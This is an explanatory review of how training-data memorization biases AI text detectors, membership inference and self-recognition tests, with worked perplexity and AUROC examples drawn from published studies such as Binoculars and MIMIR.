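# Training data memorization as a confound in AI text detection and self-knowledge tests

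## How memorized human texts get into these tests

AI text detection means distinguishing text written by a language model from text written by a person. In self-recognition, a related task, a model must distinguish its own writing from that of people or other models. Researchers test both abilities by collecting texts of known origin, hiding the labels and counting the correct answers. Many of these tests need human-written texts for comparison, and these usually come from the public internet, as does much of the training data of language models. A model may therefore already have been trained on the human texts in the test, and its score may reflect that familiarity as well as, or instead of, the ability being tested.

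The best-known case is the Constitution of the United States. In April 2023, Analytics Vidhya's *AI-Detector Flags US Constitution as AI-Generated* (2023) reported that a detector had classified the document as machine-written. By July, many news outlets had covered the story, and several detectors had produced the same result. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, attributed the error to the detectors' method, which is to look for text that a language model can easily predict. The Constitution appears many times in the training data, nearly always in identical wording, so it is extremely predictable. Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, gives the same explanation for the Declaration of Independence. Emi works for Pangram, which sells a rival kind of detector, and so has an interest in the point. But Hans, Schwarzschild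 and colleagues (2024), whose own detector relies on predictability, acknowledge the same problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, and their detector also classifies the Constitution as machine-written.

### Perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Emi's example, after "For lunch today, I ate a bowl of", the word "soup" gets a high probability and "spiders" a very low one. To score a finished text, one goes through it token by token and notes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. Perplexity sums these up in one number:

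PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of each token given those before it. Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −2.08 and −1.39, which average −1.39. Negating that average and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. If the model has memorized the passage, the four probabilities might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the perplexity falls to about 1.14, close to the minimum of 1.

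Perplexity depends on the text, the model, and what the model has read just before. Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a few sentences GPT-4 wrote about a capybara astrophysicist. Someone who knows the prompt will find them unsurprising. Without the prompt, "capybara" next to "astrophysics" looks very surprising, so a detector that uses only perplexity classifies the text as human-written.

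### Memorization, and what repetition does to it

Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each of which makes some batch of training text more probable, or equivalently, lowers its perplexity. Memorization here means that this effect lasts for a particular text, so the model continues to give it a higher probability or can even reproduce it. A text is "seen" by a model if it was in that model's training data and "unseen" otherwise.

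Training on a text once can lower a model's perplexity on it, at least briefly. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) reports an experiment in which Jing Huang inserted a text once into the continued training of OLMo-2 7B. Within 25 steps, the loss on that text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 (a perplexity of roughly 15.5 to 12), then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. The measurements stop after 200 steps, while a full training run can last well over 100,000, so they can't establish how much of the drop remains at the end.

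Under a stricter definition, a passage counts as memorized only if the model can recite it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the model the first part of a passage from its training data and lets it continue with the most probable token each time. The passage counts as extractable if the model produces the rest exactly. For example, given "My phone number is", the model would have to supply the number that followed in the training data. In the paper's experiments, the model had to recite the last 50 tokens, about 25 words.

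Some passages are easy to complete without any memory of them, so Carlini and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-2, a model of similar size with different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model that had trained on the passages. The sample deliberately favored repeated strings, so the 40% figure does not estimate the rate for ordinary text. The control matters for what follows because low perplexity can come from either memorization or predictable wording.

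Repetition had a large effect. Across strings with between 2 and 900 copies in the training data, the extractable share rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, and the models rarely recited strings with only a few. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and memorization the most widely corroborated result in this literature, and adds that larger models need fewer repeats. Repetition matters because each copy trains the model toward the same text, while training on everything else partly reverses this. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports consistent evidence from Pythia, a family of open research models. Other training data worked more strongly against the heavily duplicated sequences, but the models still retained them, which the paper takes as a sign that repeated exposure helps prevent forgetting.

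Models do not memorize every text they see in training. Membership inference, which tries to judge from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data, barely beat guessing on the Pythia models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) concludes that at scale most sequences leave no detectable trace. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that memorization varies widely from one book to the next, though the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorized several books mostly or entirely. Some models could recite famous passages from books that they had perhaps never trained on as a whole, since such passages also appear in other sources. The Constitution is thus an extreme case, and it would be a mistake to assume either that models have memorized a routine news summary to the same degree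 or that they haven't.

### The detectors and the self-recognition test

A likelihood-based detector labels a text AI-written when a language model, called the scoring model, assigns it an unusually high probability. It needs no training on labeled examples. Probability is usually reported as perplexity, which is lower for more probable text. If a paragraph about a river has a perplexity of 7 and the threshold is 10, the detector labels it AI-written. GPTZero, which Edward Tian released in January 2023, is a well-known commercial example. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes the 2026 version of GPTZero as still relying on perplexity and on "burstiness", the variation of perplexity across a text. Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, divides a text's log-perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under another, closely related model. The division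 is meant to cancel the capybara effect, in which AI-written text gets a high perplexity because it responds to an unusual prompt that the detector isn't given.

Trained detectors such as Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers that learn from labeled human and AI texts. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) shows a common way of making the labeled pairs. A language model receives the first 30 words of a customer's Yelp review and writes the rest. The customer's review is labeled "human" and the model's version "AI". The detector then has to classify reviews that were not in its training data. Such a detector has no explicit perplexity threshold, but it may still depend on perplexity. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning mostly amplifies a sensitivity to typical text that the underlying language model already had.

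A prompted detector is a general language model that is asked who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, attach a document and ask who had its ideas and who wrote its prose. The model rates each from 0 (all human) to 1 (all AI) and gives its reasons. The latest models have caught up with trained detectors, although researchers long dismissed this method. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, at a setting where each wrongly flagged about one in 10,000 English human texts.

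In a self-recognition test, a model must judge whether it wrote a text. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, have the model summarize a BBC article in one or two sentences, then test whether its internal activations distinguish this summary from the one the BBC published. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, ask the model directly, either with a yes/no question about whether it wrote the text or by having it choose the author from a list of ten models. Each model wrote only a tenth of the texts, so one that always answers "no" gets 90% on the yes/no question, and accuracy means little without that baseline. Their test contains no human texts, which removes one source of familiarity, but it measures whether a model can tell its own writing from other models' writing, not from human writing.

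Findings on self-recognition conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one group found some ability, another found that models merely chose the answer they judged best, and a third got mixed results.

### Scoring a test: five texts

Two measures recur in this literature. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly calls AI-written. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here an AI text, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the order is reversed. Here are five texts with invented perplexities, and a detector that says "AI" below 10:

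| Text | Author | Perplexity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | human | 2 | AI |
| Chatbot's answer | AI | 5 | AI |
| Chatbot's news summary | AI | 8 | AI |
| Forum post | human | 15 | human |
| Book review | human | 20 | human |

The detector misclassifies one of the three human texts, so the false positive rate is 33%. Pairing each AI text with each human text gives six pairs. The AI text has the lower perplexity in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Replacing the Constitution with an unseen letter of perplexity 18 would raise the AUROC to 1 and lower the false positive rate to 0, without any change to the detector. If instead the forum post and the review were memorized too, with perplexities of 3 and 4, the AUROC would drop to 0.

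The table also shows why AUROC is not enough on its own. To avoid flagging the Constitution, the detector would need a threshold of 2 or lower, at which it catches no AI texts, even though its AUROC of 0.67 suggests it is weak but usable. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often has little relation to how many AI texts a detector catches when its false positive rate must stay below 1%. Even 1% is high for some uses. Ardito calculates that at that rate, an honest student who hands in 70 essays would have a 50.5% chance of being falsely accused at least once.

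### Why the human texts are so often seen texts

People who build these tests need many texts that they can be sure humans wrote, and the easy way to be sure is to use old ones. Ardito notes that the human texts normally date from before the release of ChatGPT, or even of GPT-2, because later texts may be partly AI-written. Public datasets are also free, and other researchers can repeat the test on the same texts.

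These tests often take their human texts from the same sources. Hans and colleagues used news from CNN and CCNews, abstracts from PubMed, and a collection that draws on Reddit and Wikipedia. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) builds its benchmark on two public corpora, HC3 and ELI5, the latter taken from a Reddit forum. *DAMAGE* (2025) includes reviews, news, student essays, Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, all from before 2022. Desai and colleagues combined 24 public datasets and acknowledge that many of them may have been in the models' training data.

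The qualities that make these texts useful to testers also make them likely training data. They predate the training cutoff (the date after which no text entered a model's pretraining data), and they are public and widely copied. Emi names Wikipedia as a very common training source. Newer texts would avoid the overlap, but it would again be uncertain who wrote them. They would also differ from older texts in date and topic, which is a distribution shift (a systematic difference between two sets of texts other than the one under study).

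### Three places where memory can sit

In the Constitution case, the scoring model has memorized the text, which makes human writing look like AI to a likelihood-based detector. A prompted detector or a model in a self-recognition test can also have memorized a human text, but the effect need not come through perplexity. A model that recognizes a BBC summary, for example, can infer that someone at the BBC wrote it. Memorization may therefore make a text's source easier to identify for a model that answers in words.

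The model that generates the AI texts can also reproduce human writing it has memorized. Suppose a tester uses the 30-word method with the opening of a famous novel instead of a Yelp review. If the model has memorized the novel, it may continue with the original text, and the test will then include a human author's words labeled "AI". *RepreGuard* (2025) points out that output copied from training data is virtually indistinguishable from human text, so trying to detect it is futile. Commercial models can produce such copies. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced two entire novels nearly word for word. Little-known reviews are surely much less likely to be reproduced than famous books.

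Finally, a trained detector can memorize its own labeled examples. If some of them reappear in the test, it can repeat the labels it learned and score higher than it would on new texts. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial detector's training set, so they have to check for memorization indirectly. The blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors* describes one such check on books, in which Pangram marked as AI only passages that a Mistral model had wrongly inserted into the text. This made the blogger confident that Pangram does not rely on memorized examples. The result is reassuring, but the check was informal.

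It can be hard to tell whether memorization affected a result. Ardoin and colleagues also tried to separate the BBC summaries from the models' own by perplexity alone. Without the article as context, three Llama models scored close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Ministral-3-8B scored 0.32 because it tended to assign lower perplexity to the BBC's summaries than to its own. They suggest that the BBC summaries may have been in its training data. That is plausible for a public dataset from 2021, but they don't report checking for it, and some oddity in Ministral's own summaries could perhaps produce the same score. The activation-based classifier scored above 0.99 for Ministral on the same task, and familiarity with the BBC's texts might in principle have helped it, so it is unclear how much either result depends on memorization.

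## Working out which way familiarity biases a test

If Ministral had seen the BBC's summaries, this could have lowered its perplexity-based score and raised the score of the classifier trained on its activations. The direction of the bias depends on how the method uses the text to reach a verdict, so a tester who knows only that the human texts are familiar can't tell whether a result is too low or too high.

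### Three letters and a threshold

A likelihood-based detector is the simplest case. Suppose it labels a text "AI" when the average log-probability per token is above −2.5. A higher log-probability means a lower perplexity. The numbers for the three letters below are invented.

| Letter | Average log-probability per token | Perplexity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person, unseen | −3.0 | 20 | human |
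| By a chatbot | −2.0 | 7.4 | AI |
| By a person, memorized | −0.5 | 1.6 | AI |

The perplexity gap between the unseen letter and the chatbot's is realistic. The chatbot's letter has 0.37 times the perplexity of the unseen one, and *Detecting the Machine* found that the median perplexity of AI text was between 0.24 and 0.45 times that of human text.

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the chatbot's letter scores between the two human ones. Adding a second threshold, and treating anything above −1.0 as too predictable even for a chatbot, would correctly classify the memorized letter, but not one that is only partly memorized, for instance because it quotes a famous speech at length. If a fraction f of its tokens average −0.5 and the rest −3.0, the whole letter averages −3.0 + 2.5f. This average crosses −2.5 when a fifth of the letter is memorized and reaches −1.0 only when four fifths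 are, so between those points both rules classify the letter as AI text.

Weak memorization biases the test in the same direction but may not change the verdict. A shift of roughly 0.2, as after the single exposure in Huang's experiment, would move the unseen letter from −3.0 to −2.8, which is still on the human side of the threshold. Only a letter already close to the threshold would cross it.

The effect on AUROC depends on how many of the human texts are familiar. If a share m of them is seen, the AUROC of the whole test is a weighted average:

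AUROC = (1 − m) · AUROC(unseen) + m · AUROC(seen)

Suppose a detector is perfect on unseen texts but ranks every memorized text above every AI text. If 10% of the human texts are memorized, the test gives 0.9, and a reader would underestimate the detector. The formula also gives a rough check on Ministral's 0.32. If the model would otherwise have scored 0.5, roughly as the Llama models did, familiarity must have affected at least 36% of the BBC summaries, even if each of those ranked above all of Ministral's own. The model seems unlikely to be able to recite that many. If familiarity explains the score at all, a milder familiarity with most of the summaries would fit better.

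*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh, lists this problem among its limitations. Its human texts include Wikipedia and the web collection CC100, which may have been in the scoring models' training data. With a fixed threshold, this familiarity would make the detector flag too many human texts as AI. If the tester instead calibrates the threshold so that few of the familiar texts get flagged, the threshold becomes too strict and the detector misses AI texts. Calibrated likelihood-based detectors did miss much of the machine-written Kazakh, but the paper did not measure the effect of familiarity, so it is unclear whether familiarity contributed.

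### One score for two tasks

Many membership tests start from the same log-probability as these detectors. They treat a high value as a sign that the text was in the training data, where a detector treats it as a sign that a model wrote the text. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under certain assumptions the best possible score is the same for both tasks. It is the ratio

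Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

Here x is the text, P_M(x) is the probability the model assigns to it, and P_Q(x) is its probability under the true distribution of human writing. The denominator matters because some texts, such as "Thank you for your letter", are probable for both models and people, so a high P_M(x) alone is weak evidence about who wrote them.

In detection, a text comes either from the human distribution or from the model's. When both distributions are fully specified, the Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that a test that sets a threshold on the ratio of the text's two probabilities, Λ(x), catches at least as many true cases as any other test with the same false positive rate.

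The proof for membership takes more work because the text x is fixed and the uncertainty is about how the model was trained. Either all N texts in the training set are random draws from human writing, or N − 1 of them are and someone deliberately added x. The best test compares how probable the trained model is in each case. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so the proof assumes one with unlimited capacity that fits its training set perfectly. Such a model gives each text a probability equal to its share of the training set, so a text that fills 3 of 1,000 places gets a probability of 0.003.

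With this assumption, only the number of copies of x matters. The other texts are random draws in both cases, so for anyone who knows the number of copies of x, they carry no further information about whether someone added one. Write K for that number and q for P_Q(x). If nobody added x, K follows a binomial distribution with N draws and probability q. If someone did, K is 1 plus a binomial with N − 1 draws. The probability of finding exactly k copies in the second case, divided by the probability in the first, is

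[C(N−1, k−1) · q^(k−1) · (1−q)^(N−k)] / [C(N, k) · q^k · (1−q)^(N−k)] = k / (N·q)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k places out of N. The powers of (1−q) cancel, the powers of q leave 1/q, and the two counts of places leave k/N. But k/N is the text's share of the training set, which is what this model gives as P_M(x). So the result is again P_M(x)/P_Q(x).

The ratio k/(N·q) is the number of copies found divided by the number expected by chance. If the training set has 1,000 texts and q is 0.002, two copies are expected by chance. Finding six gives a ratio of 3, which means that six copies are three times as probable if someone added one.

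### What the proof assumes

The detection half of the proof holds for any model, but the membership half requires the ideal one, which gives zero probability to every text outside its training set. Everything that model writes is therefore a copy of a human text it has memorized. Real models give some probability to countless sentences that nobody has written, and the probability they give a text depends largely on how predictable its wording is.

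Real models also typically go through their training data only once. After one pass, P_M(x) is far from the text's share of the training set, so the number of copies can't be calculated from it, and the last step of the proof fails. Koike and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the ratio to approach the optimum only after a great many passes. They note that other estimates of membership may do better for models trained in a single pass.

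The theorem also limits any test's advantage over guessing to at most √(D/8), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's distribution differs from the human one. If D were 0.02, the limit would be 0.05, or 55% accuracy on an even mix of human and model text. The limit is useless for the ideal model, because D is infinite if people can write anything that is not in the training set.

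Even so, the theory supports the warning that a high ratio can mean either that the model wrote the text or that it trained on it, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose each of the three letters has an average log-probability of −3.0 per token under the human distribution. Subtracting this from the model's values gives 0 for the unseen letter, 1.0 for the chatbot's and 2.5 for the memorized one. The memorized letter still looks more machine-written than the chatbot's, even after dividing by the human probability.

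The Constitution is different because people reproduce it so often that P_Q(x) is also high. If the training set contains about as many copies as that frequency predicts, the ratio is close to 1, and an ideal detector wouldn't flag the text. Actual detectors do flag it because nobody knows P_Q(x), so they substitute something they can calculate, such as the probability under another language model or the average probability of slightly reworded versions. Reworded versions are a particularly poor substitute here, since people almost always copy the Constitution word for word. An obscure letter that appears once in the training data would be a harder problem. Its P_Q(x) is tiny, so even the ideal ratio could be enormous if the model had memorized the letter.

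### Do methods transfer in practice?

Koike and colleagues also tested methods built for either task on both tasks. They used four simple measures, seven membership tests and five detectors. They count these as 15 methods, presumably because one membership test and one detector have the same formula and get identical scores.

The membership experiment used MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile, the open text collection on which EleutherAI trained its Pythia models. MIMIR's seen texts come from the Pile's training portion and its unseen texts from the test portion, filtered to limit overlap between the two. The experiment covered five kinds of text and five Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The detection experiment used RAID, a benchmark of human and AI texts in eight domains, with AI texts from three open models: GPT-2 XL and the chat versions of MPT-30B and Llama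 2 70B. The detectors could use probabilities from the model that wrote the text.

They then ranked the methods on each task by average AUROC and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66 across all 15 methods. It was 0.78 among the ten methods that were best at membership inference. Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues designed only as a detector, had the highest average AUROC on both tasks.

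One exception is Zlib, a membership test that divides a text's loss by its compressed size. It ranked tenth at membership and fourteenth at detection. In the membership task, both groups are human writing and compress about equally well, so the division does no harm. AI text compresses better than human text and also has lower loss, so dividing loss by compressed size removes much of the difference that a detector needs.

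The correlation fits the theory but doesn't follow from it because, as the paper points out, a shared optimum doesn't guarantee that imperfect methods will rank alike. Several of the 15 methods are also close variants of plain log-probability, so one would expect them to rise and fall together anyway. The experiment didn't include a detection test on memorized human texts, so it supports the predicted confusion only indirectly.

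Binoculars was also much better at separating human from AI texts than seen from unseen ones. On news, it separated human from AI texts with AUROCs of 0.998 or higher for all three generators. On Wikipedia, it separated seen from unseen text with an AUROC of 0.52 using the smallest Pythia model and 0.61 using the largest. Ordinary seen texts barely stood out, which suggests that a text a model has seen once or twice will rarely look AI-written for that reason alone. Heavily repeated texts, such as the Constitution, are a greater risk. But the scores rose with model size, and the largest Pythia is small by current standards, so the effect may be stronger in current models.

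In the same data, at least one reversed score probably has a cause other than memorization. The probabilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are not public, so the experiment scored their texts with other models. With a small Llama 3 model, plain log-probability had an AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT's academic abstracts but only 0.385 on GPT-4's. The human abstracts came from the same benchmark both times, so familiarity with them can hardly explain why only one score fell below 0.5. The likelier reason is that GPT-4's abstracts were hard for Llama to predict. Ministral's low score could have a similar cause.

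### When the model can recognize the text

A prompted detector can label a passage from a 1990s novel as human-written because it recognizes the passage. That label is correct for every human text, so familiarity raises the detector's measured accuracy without showing that it can tell human style from machine style. The advantage disappears on unseen texts.

Desai and colleagues found related reasoning in the explanations that models gave for their verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued from a date in the text that it was older than language models. This argument makes the same inference from a text's origin to its writer, though it doesn't rely on memory of the text. It fails when a chatbot has rewritten an old human text, because the date survives the rewriting. On texts with a person's ideas in AI prose, Opus 5.5 was right about the prose 80.3%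 of the time, but only 35.4% of the time when it used this argument. Familiar texts would probably cause the same error, since a model that recognizes the story may overlook that the wording is a chatbot's.

That comparison can't show that the dates caused the errors, since the texts with convincing dates may have been harder for other reasons. A more direct check suggests that dates mattered little for strong models. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than when they got the same prompt again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, switched 29 of its verdicts on the ideas to "AI". Familiarity in general may not have raised accuracy much either. On 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower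 than on the older fiction, though the new stories may also differ from the old ones in other ways.

Many tests of prompted detectors could have this bias. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to classify 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts. The human texts came from M4GT-Bench, a public benchmark from 2024. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 99.2% accuracy, and mean accuracy rose from 52.0% for the oldest generation of models to 93.7% for the newest. Newer models are more capable, but they have also had more opportunity to train on a 2024 benchmark, and we can't tell from these scores how much each factor contributed. Using public texts doesn't guarantee a high score, however, because models of the middle generation often classified the human texts as machine-written.

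In that experiment, Yuan and colleagues found that models were not consistently better at detecting their own texts than those of other models. This result is largely safe from the problem because each detector's verdicts on the human texts were the same in both conditions, so familiarity with those texts can't have created a difference between the conditions.

In a self-recognition test too, a model that recognizes a BBC summary can correctly answer "no" without knowing anything about its own style. But a model might also judge by how natural a text seems, and claim as its own whatever it finds easy to predict. It would then claim memorized human texts, and familiarity would lower its score, as it does for a likelihood-based detector. The direction of the bias is therefore less certain for self-recognition than for the other tests.

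### Trained detectors can go either way

How familiarity affects a trained detector's verdict depends on its labeled examples. Suppose a developer labels old Wikipedia articles "human" and new chatbot answers "AI", and builds the detector on a language model that has seen the articles. The detector may learn that familiar texts are human. It will then do well on a test with more old Wikipedia articles, but may wrongly flag a new article by a person because it is unfamiliar. If the human examples are instead student essays the model hasn't seen, the model will tend to assign higher probability to the AI examples. The detector may then learn that probable texts are AI-written, and wrongly flag familiar human texts such as the Constitution.

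The classifier that Ardoin and colleagues trained on activations could have benefited from familiarity in the same way as the Wikipedia detector. They trained it on 80% of the summaries and tested it on the other 20%, and all the human-written summaries came from the BBC. Any trace of familiarity would therefore have been present in both sets, always with the label "human". But familiarity can't have been essential, because the classifiers still scored between 0.986 and 0.992 for the three Llama models, where perplexity gave no clear reversal.

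Comparing different kinds of detector on familiar texts is therefore risky. If a prompted detector beats a likelihood-based one on old Wikipedia articles, familiarity may have helped the prompted detector and hurt the other, and the gap could shrink or reverse on new texts. The table gives the expected direction of the bias for each kind of test when the human texts are familiar and the AI texts are new.

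| Test | How a familiar human text tends to look | Measured accuracy | What can weaken or reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based detector | AI-written, because it is probable | too low | Memorization is too weak to cross the threshold |
| Prompted detector | human-written, because the model knows its source | too high | The test includes AI rewrites of familiar texts |
| Self-recognition test, question in words | someone else's, because the model knows its source | too high | The model claims whatever it finds predictable |
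| Trained detector, familiar texts among its human examples | human-written | too high | The familiar texts in the test differ from those in the examples |
| Trained detector, only unseen texts among its human examples | AI-written, if the detector relies on probability | too low | The detector relies on other features of style |

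## What memorized texts do to AI text detectors

In theory, a likelihood-based detector should mistake strongly memorized human texts for AI writing. Few researchers have tested this on texts chosen for the purpose. Hans and colleagues did, but only on eleven famous texts, using their own detector, Binoculars.

### How Binoculars scores a text

Binoculars uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version further trained to follow instructions. It compares how surprising the actual words of a text are with how surprising a machine's words would be in the same places.

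The first quantity is the ordinary log-perplexity of the text under Falcon-7B-Instruct. For the second, both models predict the next token at every position. The detector takes the surprise (the negative log-probability) that each possible token would have for Falcon-7B-Instruct, weights it by the probability that Falcon-7B gives to that token, and adds up the results. The average over all positions is the log cross-perplexity:

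log X-PPL = −(1/L) · Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v) · log q(v)

Here L is the number of tokens, i indexes positions in the text, and v indexes the vocabulary. p is the probability Falcon-7B assigns to a token, and q is the probability Falcon-7B-Instruct assigns. The Binoculars score is the log-perplexity divided by the log cross-perplexity.

Suppose a text begins "For lunch today, I ate a bowl of". Falcon-7B gives "soup" a probability of 0.7, "rice" 0.2 and "spiders" 0.1, and Falcon-7B-Instruct gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The expected surprise is 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.90 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.83. The actual surprise is 0.22 if the text continues with "soup" and 3.00 if it continues with "spiders".

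If Falcon-7B picked every word at random according to its own probabilities, the score would be about 1. Human texts also average about 1. Chat models usually score lower, presumably because they favor the most likely words more strongly than Falcon-7B would. Binoculars labels a text AI-written if the score is below 0.901. GPT-4's sentences about the capybara astrophysicist have an unusually high log-perplexity of 2.20, but the odd topic also raises the expected surprise, and the score is 0.73.

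### Eleven famous texts

Memorization lowers both the actual surprise and the expected surprise in the ratio. Suppose both models know a passage by heart and give the correct next word a probability of 0.95 and one other word 0.05. The actual surprise is 0.05 and the expected surprise is 0.20, a ratio of about 0.26. That is no more extreme than the ratio for "soup", although the actual surprise is less than a quarter as large. Dividing by the expected surprise therefore reduces the effect of memorization but can't remove it, because nearly every word in a memorized text is the expected one, while ordinary human writing includes some less expected words, like "rice" and "spiders".

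The results for six of the eleven texts show how uneven the effect is.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | AI |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | AI |
| Passage from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | AI |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | human |
| Passage from *Harry Potter* | 2.59 | 2.69 | 0.97 | human |
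| "To Fall in Love With You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | human |

The Constitution had the lowest score of the eleven texts, and only the three marked "AI" scored below the threshold. The first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* and a passage from *Crime and Punishment* both scored 0.99, close to the human average.

"Blowin' in the Wind" is nearly as predictable as the speech, and far more predictable than an unreleased song by the same writer, Bob Dylan. Perplexity alone would make it look more machine-like than the capybara text, but dividing by cross-perplexity puts it just on the human side of the threshold. The passage from *Cosmos* has a log-perplexity close to that of the *Harry Potter* passage, and it falls below the threshold mainly because its cross-perplexity is high. Memorization is therefore a doubtful explanation for the *Cosmos* error, though a convincing one for the other two.

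The check has no matched set of obscure texts, so it can't give an error rate for memorized writing. Falcon-7B is also a small model, and a larger one might have memorized *Harry Potter* well enough to flag it as AI-generated.

Hans and colleagues defend these verdicts by pointing out that a language model is likely to produce text it has memorized. They say Binoculars measures whether a similar model could have generated the text. This defense is reasonable if the user wants to catch copying, because a student who hands in the Constitution as an essay has done something wrong whether the words came from a chatbot or a book. Hans and colleagues concede that the same verdict is undesirable when someone uses the detector to remove AI text from a training corpus, since the Constitution would be removed too. The defense also fails when the question is who wrote the text, as in an accusation against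 an author. Detection benchmarks are scored on authorship too, so labeling the Constitution as AI text counts as an error.

### Seen human texts against machine continuations

Famous texts are an extreme case. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) provides evidence on more ordinary texts, although its subject is membership inference. Some researchers had begun to use AI texts as the "unseen" group in membership tests, and Naseh and Mireshghallah suspected that the tests would mistake the AI texts for training data.

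The target model was GPT-Neo 2.7B, and the human texts were seen and unseen Wikipedia articles and arXiv papers from MIMIR. They gave the first 30 tokens of each unseen text to a generator, which continued it for up to 200 tokens. Five models, including GPT-Neo, served as generators. They tested how well five membership scores separated the seen human texts from the unseen ones, and from the machine continuations. The simplest score is the text's loss, or log-perplexity, under GPT-Neo.

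On Wikipedia, the loss separated seen from unseen human texts with an AUROC of 0.657. When Llama 3.1's continuations replaced the unseen texts, the AUROC fell to 0.198, so a continuation had a lower loss than a seen human text in about 80% of pairs. On arXiv, the AUROC for seen human texts against Llama 2's continuations was 0.694, so the human texts usually had the lower loss.

We can use the same numbers to measure how well a perplexity-based detector works on familiar human texts. Its AUROC is 1 minus the reported AUROC, because the detector is supposed to pick out the AI text.

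| Generator | Detection AUROC, Wikipedia | Detection AUROC, arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.762 | 0.674 |
| Pythia | 0.691 | 0.543 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.569 | 0.306 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.802 | 0.676 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.613 | 0.387 |

In eight of the ten comparisons, the model still tends to assign lower probability to human text it has seen than to machine text. In the other two, the order is reversed. Ordinary exposure therefore doesn't always make human writing look AI-generated, but it leaves a perplexity-based detector only a small margin for telling the two apart, and that margin depends heavily on which model wrote the AI texts.

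The experiment does not compare the AI texts with the unseen human texts, which would show how much memorization hurts detection. We can estimate the result roughly by assuming that the losses in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread. Each AUROC then corresponds to a distance between two groups' average losses, and adding the two measured distances gives the missing one. With unseen human texts, the detection AUROC would be about 0.89 instead of 0.80 for Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia, and about 0.62 instead of 0.31 for Llama 2 on arXiv. These estimates may exaggerate the effect of memorization, because the unseen texts that remain after MIMIR's overlap filter may have rarer wording, and a higher loss for that reason alone.

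The Zlib score, which divides a text's loss by its compressed size, separated Llama 2's arXiv texts from seen human texts almost perfectly, with a reported AUROC of 0.996. This also suggests that the Llama 2 texts were unusual, probably shorter or more repetitive than the human papers. Being shorter could have raised their average loss, since a model predicts the opening of a text with little context. Zlib was also the only one of the five scores whose AUROC stayed above 0.5 against every generator in both collections.

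Two other scores, Min-K% and Min-K%++, use only a text's least probable tokens. They detected AI text better than the loss did in 19 of 20 comparisons, while Zlib and a score that compares the loss with a second model's did worse than the loss in 19 of 20. Min-K%++, which also adjusts each token's score for how spread out the model's predictions were, had a detection AUROC between 0.73 and 0.98 on Wikipedia. But against GPT-3.5 on arXiv, its AUROC was also below chance, at 0.47.

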